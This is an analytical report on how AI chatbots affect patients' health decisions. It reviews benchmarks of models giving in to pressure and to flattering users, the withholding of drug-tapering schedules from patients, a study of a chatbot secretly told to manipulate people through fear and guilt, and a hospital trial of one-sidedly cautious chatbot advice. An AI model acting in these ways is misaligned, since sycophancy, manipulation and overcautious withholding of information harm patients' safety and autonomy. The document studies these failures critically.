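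Users' feedback contributed to this problem and helped to end it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings recorded whether people liked a reply, while in complaints users could explain what was wrong with it. Patients may not be able to rely on complaints in the same way, because omissions are harder to notice than gushing praise. If a chatbot left out one risk of a tablet, most patients would never know they had a reason to object.

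OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people tire of and advice they later regret. But it would not help a patient whose priorities an app had changed, because she might be satisfied for years.

### Giving way to the patient

A system that never pressures patients can still fail them. The gardener should hear at least once that a stroke could end her gardening. If a chatbot praises her decision to stop the tablets, she may never have a reason to reconsider. Doctors are similarly tempted to agree when patients ask for treatments they don't need.

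In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models play an emergency doctor responding to such requests. Another model played a patient who wanted a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. Medical guidelines advise against all three, and the "doctor" had the relevant guideline in its instructions. The patient kept asking over ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as fear, stories about friends or supposed scientific studies.

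Over 1,425 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never agreed to the request, while Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan about half the time. Across all models, patients got the scan in 44% of conversations and opioids in 27%, perhaps because the harms of an unnecessary scan are less obvious. The five tactics worked about equally well, though the study was too small to detect modest differences. Two doctors who checked 95 conversations nearly always agreed with the automatic judges about whether the model had given in.

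Peng and colleagues ran these tests in October 2025, so newer models may do better or worse, though the newer models in their sample did not consistently do better than the older ones. Their results show that a model can be told to communicate with empathy and still hold firm. Holding firm in these cases does not override anyone's refusal, because a patient with capacity can refuse any treatment but cannot require a doctor to provide one.

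*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) covers more everyday situations. It uses 600 conversations in which a user holds a dangerous belief about health and defends it with growing insistence over five messages. The user might say that acting on the belief worked before, that friends agree or that an article confirms it, and finally demands agreement. Averaged over 20 models, the share of replies supporting the belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the second and 75.7% after the last. Even the most resistant model, GPT-5.4-Mini, gave in at some point in half of its conversations. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the share of unsafe replies from 58% to about 44%.

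The messages were scripted in advance, regardless of what the model said. Some real people might have accepted a good answer after the first message, so the figures are better evidence of what persistence can do than of how often patients receive bad advice. Still, most of the models evidently had the right answer at the start and abandoned it without being given good evidence against it.

### When a relative does the talking

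The person asking the questions may not be the patient. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases in which somebody seeks advice about an ageing parent, a child or an animal. A language model played the caregiver. In some conversations it asked neutral questions, and in others it said it preferred an option that was worse for the patient according to clinical guidance. Six recent models gave advice, and another model judged it.

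The researchers looked at cases where a model had given appropriate advice to a neutral first question. Over five exchanges, a caregiver's preference for the worse option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases after the caregiver's first message, 42% after the second and 70% after the fifth. With neutral follow-up questions, the figure reached only 19%. The automatic judge may have overestimated the effect. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample of conversations found a difference in the same direction, but less than half as large.

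In the 112 cases about older people where the patient could plausibly have asked for advice herself, inappropriate advice rose by about 35 points when she stated the preference and 33 when her adult child did. The models seem to have responded to the wishes of whoever was typing, largely regardless of who would live with the consequences.

The models also seldom asked what the patient wanted. Mishra and colleagues examined the first inappropriate reply in each conversation with a caregiver who preferred the worse option. Only 12.6% of these replies asked about the patient's own wishes or suggested checking them. Where the advice stayed appropriate throughout, 17.5% of the final replies did so. A model may have asked earlier in the conversation, but both figures are low for advice about another adult's care.

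Suppose the gardener's son thinks she should give up gardening after a fall, and asks a chatbot whether she needs the balance exercises her physiotherapist recommended. If the chatbot agrees that she could stay indoors instead, it pleases the son, who is its user, and the gardener may not know about the conversation. In Miss T's case, the doctors at least heard the refusal from the patient herself, so they could ask whether her mother had influenced it.

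An instruction to put the patient's care first modestly reduced inappropriate advice in the cases about children. When parents wanted the worse option and argued for it, for instance out of fear or for practical reasons, the rate of inappropriate advice fell from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Would a model accept an informed refusal?

There seems to be no published test of whether current models accept a patient's informed refusal or keep trying to change the patient's mind. Such a test would need a patient who has decision-making capacity, knows the risks and refuses, and would record how the model responds.

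In some of Joy and Farhan's test conversations, the user resists going to hospital and is mistaken about the danger. A reply counts as safe only if it upholds the medical advice, so a model that repeated its advice in all five replies would get full marks, and one that added "but the decision is yours" would get no credit for the addition. Training a model to do well on such tests might make it less sycophantic but also less willing to accept a refusal.

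*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures respect for autonomy. It tested ten openly available models on 400 written dilemmas in medical ethics and 400 questions from an existing collection. Other models scored each answer for autonomy from 0 to 2, based on whether it respected the patient's right to decide, offered enough information for a choice, and took account of individual values and objections. On the dilemmas, the models averaged about 1.64 without ethical instructions and about 1.73 with instructions based on World Health Organization guidance, although one model did much worse with the guidance. An instruction to "first, do no harm" lowered the autonomy scores of eight of the ten models on the dilemmas, which suggests that telling a model to be careful can make it slightly less respectful of patients' choices, but there was no such pattern on the existing questions.

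Each model in this study wrote a single answer to each question, so the study doesn't show how a model reacts when a patient refuses its advice. Results from written answers are also inconsistent. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) reports that most models do best on autonomy and justice and often put them ahead of the best medical outcome, whereas the models Yang and colleagues tested scored highest on promoting the patient's welfare.

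Fewer studies observe people talking to models. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) analyses conversations between language models and study participants, and finds that the models typically preserved people's autonomy but rarely involved them in the decision. The first finding is mildly reassuring about whether models pressure patients, but a model that doesn't involve a patient is unlikely to find out why she is refusing.

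A model can also make a refusal harder to carry out, even if it isn't trying to persuade anyone. *IatroBench* (2026) describes models that give doctors a schedule for gradually reducing a drug but withhold it from patients. Developers' worries about liability may be part of the reason. If the gardener's tablets were dangerous to stop suddenly, she would need that schedule to act on her decision safely. Without it, she might keep taking them or stop all at once.

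A direct test could use pairs of simulated patients who refuse the same knee operation. One wrongly believes that recovery takes two years, while the other knows the facts and would rather live with the pain. A good adviser would correct the first patient's mistake, check that the second understood what she was declining, and then accept her refusal. Researchers would have to score the two conversations differently, because counting how many patients eventually agreed would reward the adviser for pressing the second until she gave in. They would also need to repeat the test with real people, who may give in sooner than a simulated patient or close the app.

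## How far can AI systems move people's health decisions today?

In health experiments so far, talking with a chatbot has changed people's stated intentions modestly at most, and written information has often worked just as well. But people report acting on chatbots' everyday advice, and AI systems have been more persuasive than champion debaters in arguments about politics. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI system can reverse a real patient's informed refusal.

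Nearly one in three Americans use AI tools for health information and advice, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

### Parents and the HPV vaccine

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) prevents about 90% of the cancers that the virus causes, but many parents hesitate to give it to their children. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to one of four groups. One group received no message, and the other three spent at least three minutes reading or chatting. One of those three read official material from their country's health agency. The other two chatted with GPT-4o, which had instructions to persuade them and a record of each parent's main reason for hesitating. It wrote to one group in its usual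 style, with long answers and bullet points, and to the other in a sentence or two at a time.

Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year, from 0 to 100. An earlier version of the paper, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), gives the results in points for the 930 parents who completed the surveys and passed the researchers' checks. Their ratings averaged 28 at the start. Compared with no message, the default chatbot raised the average by about 10 points, the chattier one by about 7 and the official material by about 12. The gap between the default chatbot and the official material could easily be due to chance, but the chattier version did clearly worse than the material. The published paper gives similar results as Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, with 0.48 for the default chatbot, 0.33 for the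 chattier one and 0.53 for the official material. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

The chatbots' effects also faded sooner. After 45 days, parents who had read the official material still rated their likelihood about 7 points higher than those who had received no message, while neither chatbot had a detectable effect. The two versions of the paper differ on the 15-day results. In the earlier one, both chatbots' effects had already disappeared, but ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that in the published version the chattier chatbot still had some effect.

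No group reported vaccinating more children than any other. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the researchers suggest that 45 days may have been too short, and that parents also need time, money and a doctor they can get to. Those obstacles are real but can't fully explain the result, because Sehgal and colleagues also showed American parents a link for booking a pharmacy vaccination, and neither the chatbots nor the official material made them more likely to click on it. Clicking takes little effort, so some of the higher ratings may have reflected politeness or a passing mood.

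A chatbot's apparent effectiveness depends on what it is compared with. Sehgal and colleagues could have reported a success if they had compared the chatbots only with no message. They describe another HPV trial, by Xu and colleagues, in which a chatbot raised parents' intentions by about 4 points more than an official brochure did. But parents spent an average of 12 minutes with that chatbot, while those given the brochure had to spend only one minute on it. Sehgal and colleagues' comparison may overstate how well written material works, since few parents outside a study would read a health agency's web page for three minutes. Parents in their trial chose to spend over a minute longer with the default chatbot than with the official material.

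In a Chinese trial reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave parents of middle-school girls two weeks' access to a chatbot. Only about 7% of these parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, but that was almost four times the share among parents with usual care (about 2%). They were also more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%). But the chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. More than 70% were willing at the start, and that share fell slightly in both groups. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents take the next step, but the trial provides little evidence about whether it could change the mind of someone who had refused.

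### Following a chatbot's advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, has tested how often people act on more ordinary advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also given the control group advice about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it.

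People who had talked about health followed the advice in 73.0% of cases, against 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. (These figures come from an automatic sorting of the conversations by topic, so they don't average out to the overall 75.6%.)

The health figure does not show how much the chatbot changed people's decisions. Someone who already planned to walk more counts as having followed the chatbot's advice if it suggested walking. No group discussed health without receiving advice, so we don't know how many people would have done the same things anyway. The researchers also relied on people's own accounts, and some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that not all of them were simply doing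 what they already planned.

More worryingly, people did not seem to become much more careful when more was at stake. A language model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people followed even the advice with the highest ratings. People with very severe problems followed the advice least often, but 62% still did. The stakes were high only in relative terms, because the researchers did not recruit people who were ill, and few conversations can have involved anything like surgery.

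Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the chatbot had only some demographic information and a few questionnaire answers, far less than a medical record contains. People also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had not deliberately varied the flattery.

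Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit to well-being from discussing personal problems. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed them felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no difference. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both take advice and feel better. The share of people whose answers suggested new depression or anxiety was about the same in every group.

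The researchers used a separate program to block harmful replies before participants could see them, but only about 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. The advice was therefore mostly reasonable, and people readily followed it, yet it left them no better off than a chat about hobbies did. A clinic could not conclude that a chatbot's advice suited its patients just because they followed it.

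### Choosing between two supplements

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot deliberately tries to steer people. They ran nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The 3,189 participants in the health studies chose between two food supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked faster or more reliably but carried more risk of side effects. Participants didn't know that the researchers had invented both supplements.

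Participants first rated their preference between two supplements. Some then read cards with reviews that favoured one of them, while others talked to the chatbot, which had secret instructions to promote one. In half of these conversations, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they contained only the goal and a rule against deceiving anyone. The studies of public policy and investments had the same design. The table gives the share of people who switched to the promoted option after initially preferring the other, calculated from the paper's counts.

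| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot with a goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |

In the health studies, the odds of switching were 1.42 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.82). The odds ratios were 2.10 for public policy and 3.44 for finance. Without the manipulative instructions, the health chatbot was no better than the cards at getting people to switch, and possibly worse (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.62 to 1.02). It was worse than the cards at strengthening the preference of people who already leaned toward the option it promoted.

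Neither version changed what people did. About one in ten participants in each group gave up part of their payment for a trial supply of the supplement they had chosen, and about one in five asked to consult a health adviser. The researchers measured all this in the same session, so they can't tell whether the changes in preference lasted.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, describes the AI as least effective on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, one of which is that the cards were unusually persuasive in the health studies and made the chatbot look weak by comparison. The table partly supports this, because the manipulative chatbot persuaded a larger share of people to switch supplements than to switch sides on public policy. It looks less effective on health only because the health cards also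 did so well. But the cards' success cannot explain why the chatbot without manipulative instructions had its lowest rate of switching in the health studies.

It is also unclear why the health cards worked. Akbulut and colleagues think people may have trusted the cards because they looked like reviews by ordinary users. But people may also change their minds easily about two supplements they have only just heard of. A group that rated the supplements twice without reading anything in between would have shown which explanation was right. These studies, unlike the HPV trial, had no such group.

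The other suggested reason is that Gemini's safety training made it a dull conversational partner on health. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the non-manipulative health chatbot 2.78 for how knowledgeable it seemed, against 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy, and they also found it more repetitive. The manipulative version scored higher, at 3.32, and changed more minds. This fits the explanation, but people may also rate a chatbot as less knowledgeable because they rejected its advice. Nobody compared the model with and without the safety training. The invented products can't be the main problem, because the investment funds were invented too and the chatbot promoted those very effectively.

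Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the public policy conversations. In those, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was told to manipulate people, and 8.8% did when it was given only a goal. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, though this is only a correlation. We therefore don't know how often the health chatbot used such tactics, or whether they caused the extra switching.

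### Stronger persuasion in politics

Researchers have found larger effects in arguments about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss UK policies by text message with either an AI system or a human. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, ordinary people shifted ratings by 4.7 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13. Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

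The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

This may help explain why the HPV chatbots were unimpressive. They wrote about 620 words per conversation, roughly the length of the official material, so they had no advantage in how much information they gave. The political chatbots wrote nearly 2,000 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. The HPV chatbot limited to short answers was also the weaker of the two. A longer conversation about vaccines might therefore have a larger effect, but a parent's decision about a child may be harder to change than an opinion about a policy.

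AI can also influence what people do, at least when acting is easy. Hackenburg and colleagues found it more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The donations were real, but giving money at the end of a conversation takes less effort than arranging a vaccination, and donors don't have to live with the result the way patients live with the result of an operation.

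An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, while using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person mattered less. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, apparently because the models made more claims and more of those were false.

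Newer models may not face this trade-off. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, but 95.7% of them passed the accuracy check. The 2026 study tested only one model, but it suggests that checking a chatbot's facts would not be enough to protect patients from one-sided advice.

These political results also suggest that the health trials may not show the most that AI can do. Sehgal and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues both used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. Persuasiveness also varies between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven models and finds that all of them changed attitudes more than campaign advertisements did. Claude models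 were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least.

How developers train a model may matter more than its age. The health trials used general-purpose models with some extra instructions, and none used a model trained specifically to change people's decisions. A chatbot that a clinic trained on completed consents could be much more persuasive than anything in these trials.

### Can people tell when the advice is bad?

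A persuasive chatbot does less harm if people notice when it is wrong. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to work out what might be wrong and whether to see a GP or go to hospital. Those who used a chatbot made no better decisions than those who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

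According to the published paper, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios when they worked alone, but people using the same chatbots did so in only about a third of cases. Users often left out information the chatbot needed, and when it gave them good and bad suggestions together, they struggled to tell them apart. So people don't simply follow a chatbot's advice, but when they depart from it, they may well discard the good parts.

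Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people notice bad advice. They showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and the rest by an older language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated the inaccurate ones about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. They were judging answers about other people's problems, so they had less reason to be careful than a patient would.

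*What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that people without medical training have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation, which makes them both more dependent on the system and easier for it to sway. They can catch some mistakes more easily than others. The gardener would know a chatbot was wrong if it told her that a little dizziness wouldn't bother her, but she would have no easy way to tell if it was wrong that her tablets couldn't be causing the dizziness.

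### Has anyone tried to reverse a real refusal?

None of these studies tried to reverse a real patient's informed refusal, and no published study seems to have done so. The HPV trial comes closest, but its participants were parents deciding for their children, and many had not refused the vaccine. To take part, they only needed an eligible child who was unvaccinated or whose vaccination status they didn't know. The researchers also didn't establish whether the parents who opposed the vaccine understood what they were turning down.

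People who changed their minds in the other experiments had little to lose. Someone who switches between two supplements or comes round to a policy can switch back the next day. A patient who has refused a knee operation may be much harder to persuade, because she may have lived with the pain for years and talked the decision over with her family. But if she is frightened, tired or dependent on the clinic, as Miss T was when she gave in to her mother, she may be much easier to persuade. Experiments on paid volunteers at home can't show which is more likely. They also can't show what an app could do over a year, since most of them gave each participant a single conversation of 20 minutes or less.

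Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because they did not think causing participants real harm was defensible. The most direct experiment, in which an AI system would try to wear down patients who have refused treatment, would be even harder to justify.

Even a weak effect could matter if many clinics used the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot persuaded one in ten of the patients who would otherwise refuse, whether or not the operation suited them. In the earlier example of 100 patients offered a knee operation, about four would change their minds, and about three of those would have an operation they would be better off without.

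## What happened when hospital patients could ask a chatbot before their appointment?

In June 2025 a public hospital in Sichuan, China, began offering some patients a chatbot to consult before they saw a doctor. Patients offered the chatbot received fewer prescriptions and more tests than other patients of the same doctors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, attribute both differences to the chatbot's advice, which warned patients about medicines and encouraged tests. This experiment used the hospital's treatment records, whereas the laboratory studies of persuasion mostly measured what people said they would do.

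### How the experiment worked

The hospital's outpatient doctors see about 900 patients a day, for roughly nine minutes each. Most patients come from rural areas, and 44% of those in the study were farmers. They book directly with a specialist, so they have no family doctor to explain their condition beforehand.

The researchers randomly divided 179 doctors into 117 whose patients might get the chatbot and 62 whose patients would not. For the 12,498 appointments then booked online with the 117 doctors, they randomly chose which patients to send a link to the chatbot. After excluding patients who did not turn up, they compared 5,828 visits by patients who were sent the link with 5,838 by patients who were not. The doctors did not know about the experiment.

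Randomising appointments let the researchers compare patients of the same doctor, so any difference between them could not be due to some doctors prescribing more than others. The researchers also randomised doctors to find out whether seeing patients who had used the chatbot would change how a doctor treated other patients.

A startup had built the chatbot on a general-purpose language model. Patients received a link to it as soon as they booked, on average a day before the visit, along with a message from the hospital encouraging them to use it. They used it before 998 visits, or 17% of the visits for which they had received a link. Younger people, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to try it.

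The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Chen (2025), in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, planned for two weeks and 210 doctors and listed visit length among the main outcomes. The experiment ran for a month instead, and the paper gives no results for visit length. The public registration also doesn't mention any slant in the chatbot's advice, so Chen and colleagues may have come up with their explanation for the results later.

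### What the chatbot told patients

Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Most conversations consisted of one message and one reply. The chatbot usually brought up medicines and tests itself. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11% of messages and tests in 8.5%, but 59% of replies discussed medicines and 58% discussed tests. Almost nobody asked about antibiotics, but 18% of replies mentioned them.

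Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each mention by whether the chatbot recommended the treatment or test and whether it raised a caution.

| Topic | Recommended without caution | Recommended with caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| General medicines | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |
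| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |

The chatbot gave cautions in 69.7% of mentions of general medicines and 87.6% of mentions of antibiotics, but in only 3.3% of mentions of tests. It still recommended general medicines in 63% of mentions, usually with a warning.

Any careful adviser would show some of this gap, because medicines have side effects and most blood tests are harmless. The rules for classifying replies also widened it. They counted listing a test with its purpose as a recommendation, and saying that a drug would not work as a caution. One such caution explained that antibiotics can't relieve the pressure inside a damaged tooth, which is sound advice. But tests can cost money and cause false alarms, and the chatbot hardly ever mentioned this.

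Six other models showed the same slant when Chen and colleagues sent them 957 of the patients' opening messages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. When they mentioned a test, they recommended it without caution 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For medicines, the range was 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that the models would not differ so much if their caution reflected only the medical evidence, so developers' choices must determine how cautious they are. But some of the variation comes from how the mentions were classified. GPT-4o often wrote phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe", which counted as recommendations without caution. Models can also differ in ways that no developer chose, for example because they learned from different text.

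Chen and colleagues point to legal liability as a reason developers might want this pattern. A patient who reacts badly to a recommended drug might sue, whereas the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one aim. The explanation is still an inference, because the experiment did not vary anyone's legal risk, and a developer who cared only about patients' safety might include many of the same warnings. It also fits poorly with results from another Chinese chatbot, Baidu's ERNIE Bot. In 384 trials with simulated patients, described by UNSW (2025), ERNIE Bot called for unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of consultations but also gave inappropriate medicines in 57.8%.

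### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%. It raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points and those of antibiotics by 1.5. Patients' medicines cost slightly less and their tests probably cost slightly more, so the total cost of a visit hardly changed.

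These are intention-to-treat effects, which average over everyone who received a link, including the 83% who never used it. To estimate the effect on actual users, imagine 100 appointments with a link. About 17 patients use the chatbot, and 4.6 fewer visits end with a prescription. If the link made no difference to those who ignored it, the whole reduction must have happened among the 17:

effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

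The same calculation gives an increase of about 16 points in testing. Chen and colleagues describe the estimates for users as roughly five times as large as those for the offer, but dividing by 0.171 makes them nearly six times as large.

A fall of 27 points is surprisingly large for what was usually a single exchange with a chatbot. The hospital's message may have prompted some patients to prepare in other ways or to ask a different AI system, in which case the calculation overstates the chatbot's effect. The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who takes up such an offer. On the other hand, the patients in Sichuan only had to ask the doctor a question or not request antibiotics, which is easier than arranging a vaccination, as the parents in the HPV trials had to do.

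It is not clear that anyone's health improved. Patients with a link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but this difference is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Patients may also have stayed away because they felt better informed, even if their health had not improved. Some of the prescriptions that doctors didn't write were probably unnecessary, since Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, but others may have been for drugs that patients needed. The extra tests may have found diseases or wasted money. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that the chatbot made patients better off overall.

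### Which doctors changed their decisions

The effect depended heavily on the doctor. After the experiment, the researchers asked doctors whether medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere is helpful, and whether patients should closely follow their doctors' recommendations. The table groups the same doctors by their answer to each question and shows the effect of offering the chatbot, in percentage points, for each group.

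| Doctors | Visits with any prescription | Visits with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Find patients' outside knowledge "very helpful" | −10.4 | +9.4 |
| Do not go that far | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Strongly agree that patients should follow recommendations | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| Do not strongly agree | −6.8 | +4.6 |

Doctors who stress their authority wrote prescriptions at about 3% fewer visits. Chen and colleagues call the effects among these doctors largely absent, which is roughly true of testing. The patients doctors saw that month might also have influenced how they answered the questions.

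Prescribing records from before the experiment avoid that problem. The chatbot reduced prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine by 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed it more often than was typical in their department, and by 0.5 points among other doctors. For antibiotics, the reductions were 2.2 and 0.3 points.

The doctors do not seem to have learned anything from chatbot users that changed how they treated other patients. Patients without a link received similar treatment whether or not their doctor was also seeing chatbot users, and the experiment had no detectable effect on doctors' habits after it ended. Only about one in twelve of the 117 doctors' online patients had used the chatbot, so a doctor could easily have missed any pattern.

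The patients may have changed more. From October to December, visits by those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, even though their links to it had long expired. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared, and the difference in tests was only marginally significant. If the difference in tests is real, these patients may have gone on to consult other AI systems, or a single conversation may have left them wanting more tests.

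### Compliance and refusal

Only 13% of patients answered a survey after their visit, and those with a link were less likely to answer than the others. Among those who answered, 83% of patients with a link were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer patients with a link intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90%), and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. But according to the hospital's records, patients with a link were just as likely as the others to buy the medicines and complete the tests their doctors had ordered.

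Doctors who saw chatbot users tended to say that these patients described their symptoms more clearly but complied less. Only 171 doctors answered, so these differences are uncertain too.

The survey did not establish what patients understood, so it cannot show whether lower compliance reflected informed refusal. A patient who does not intend to comply fully may have understood the advice and decided against it, or she may be confused because two advisers disagreed, or frightened by a warning about a rare side effect. If she quietly plans to skip her tablets, she also has not told her doctor that she is refusing them.

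The drop in prescriptions does not necessarily mean that patients refused drugs, either. Chen and colleagues know what patients typed to the chatbot and what doctors prescribed, but not what they said to each other in the consulting room. Some patients may have turned a drug down, while others may have stopped asking for one or described their symptoms so well that the doctor saw no need for it.

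### Better questions or borrowed caution?

The chatbot may have enabled patients to question overprescribing. Prescriptions fell most among the doctors who had prescribed the most, whose decisions a well-informed patient would have had most reason to question. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier Chinese experiment in which simulated patients who showed some knowledge of antibiotics were prescribed fewer of them and treated less courteously. A similar response from doctors would explain why real patients received fewer prescriptions and had a slightly worse opinion of the visit. If so, the chatbot strengthened corrective feedback by giving patients a reason to question needless antibiotics they would otherwise have accepted.

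But patients may instead have been repeating the developer's caution to their doctors. Most had asked the chatbot about their symptoms, and it warned them about the risks of medicines without being asked. The rise in testing fits this explanation better. Tests were the largest item on the average bill, at 93 yuan compared with 78 for medicines. If patients had simply become better at questioning unnecessary care, they might have challenged some of those tests, but they had more of them, as the chatbot had advised.

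The developer's caution therefore explains more of the results, but both accounts could be true. A patient who repeats a slanted warning may still be right about a particular antibiotic. To test the two accounts, researchers could randomly assign patients to chatbots that differ in how cautious they are about medicines and tests, and have independent doctors judge whether each prescription was needed. If prescriptions fell only with the cautious chatbot, whether or not the drugs were needed, patients would be passing on its slant. They would be using their own judgement if they turned down mainly unnecessary drugs whichever chatbot they used.

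### When many patients make the same objection

The doctors in Sichuan did not determine their patients' feedback, but many patients had consulted the same chatbot, so their objections were not independent of one another.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that she prescribes a drug too freely, and that each patient is twice as likely to object if she does. One objection moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. If ten patients object independently, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, and she should change her habits. Now suppose all ten are repeating a chatbot's warning, and that the chatbot is twice as likely to give the warning if doctors overuse the drug. The first objection still moves the odds to 2:1, but the other nine add nothing. If the chatbot warns about every drug regardless of the evidence, the odds stay at 1:1 however many patients object.

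Real patients fall somewhere in between, because they add their own experience to what they have read. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth, when ρ is the correlation between any two of them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between patients, 100 patients provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more patients can't raise that figure above ten.

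Using chatbots from different companies may not give patients much more independent advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, three models with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Forecasting isn't medicine, but the six models that Chen and colleagues tested were all quick to recommend tests too.

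Agreement between models is not necessarily a fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect, since they may all fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. All six models may recommend tests because testing is often sensible, just as doctors who learned from the same textbooks often agree. But a doctor would be wrong to treat ten patients who used such models as ten independent sources of evidence.

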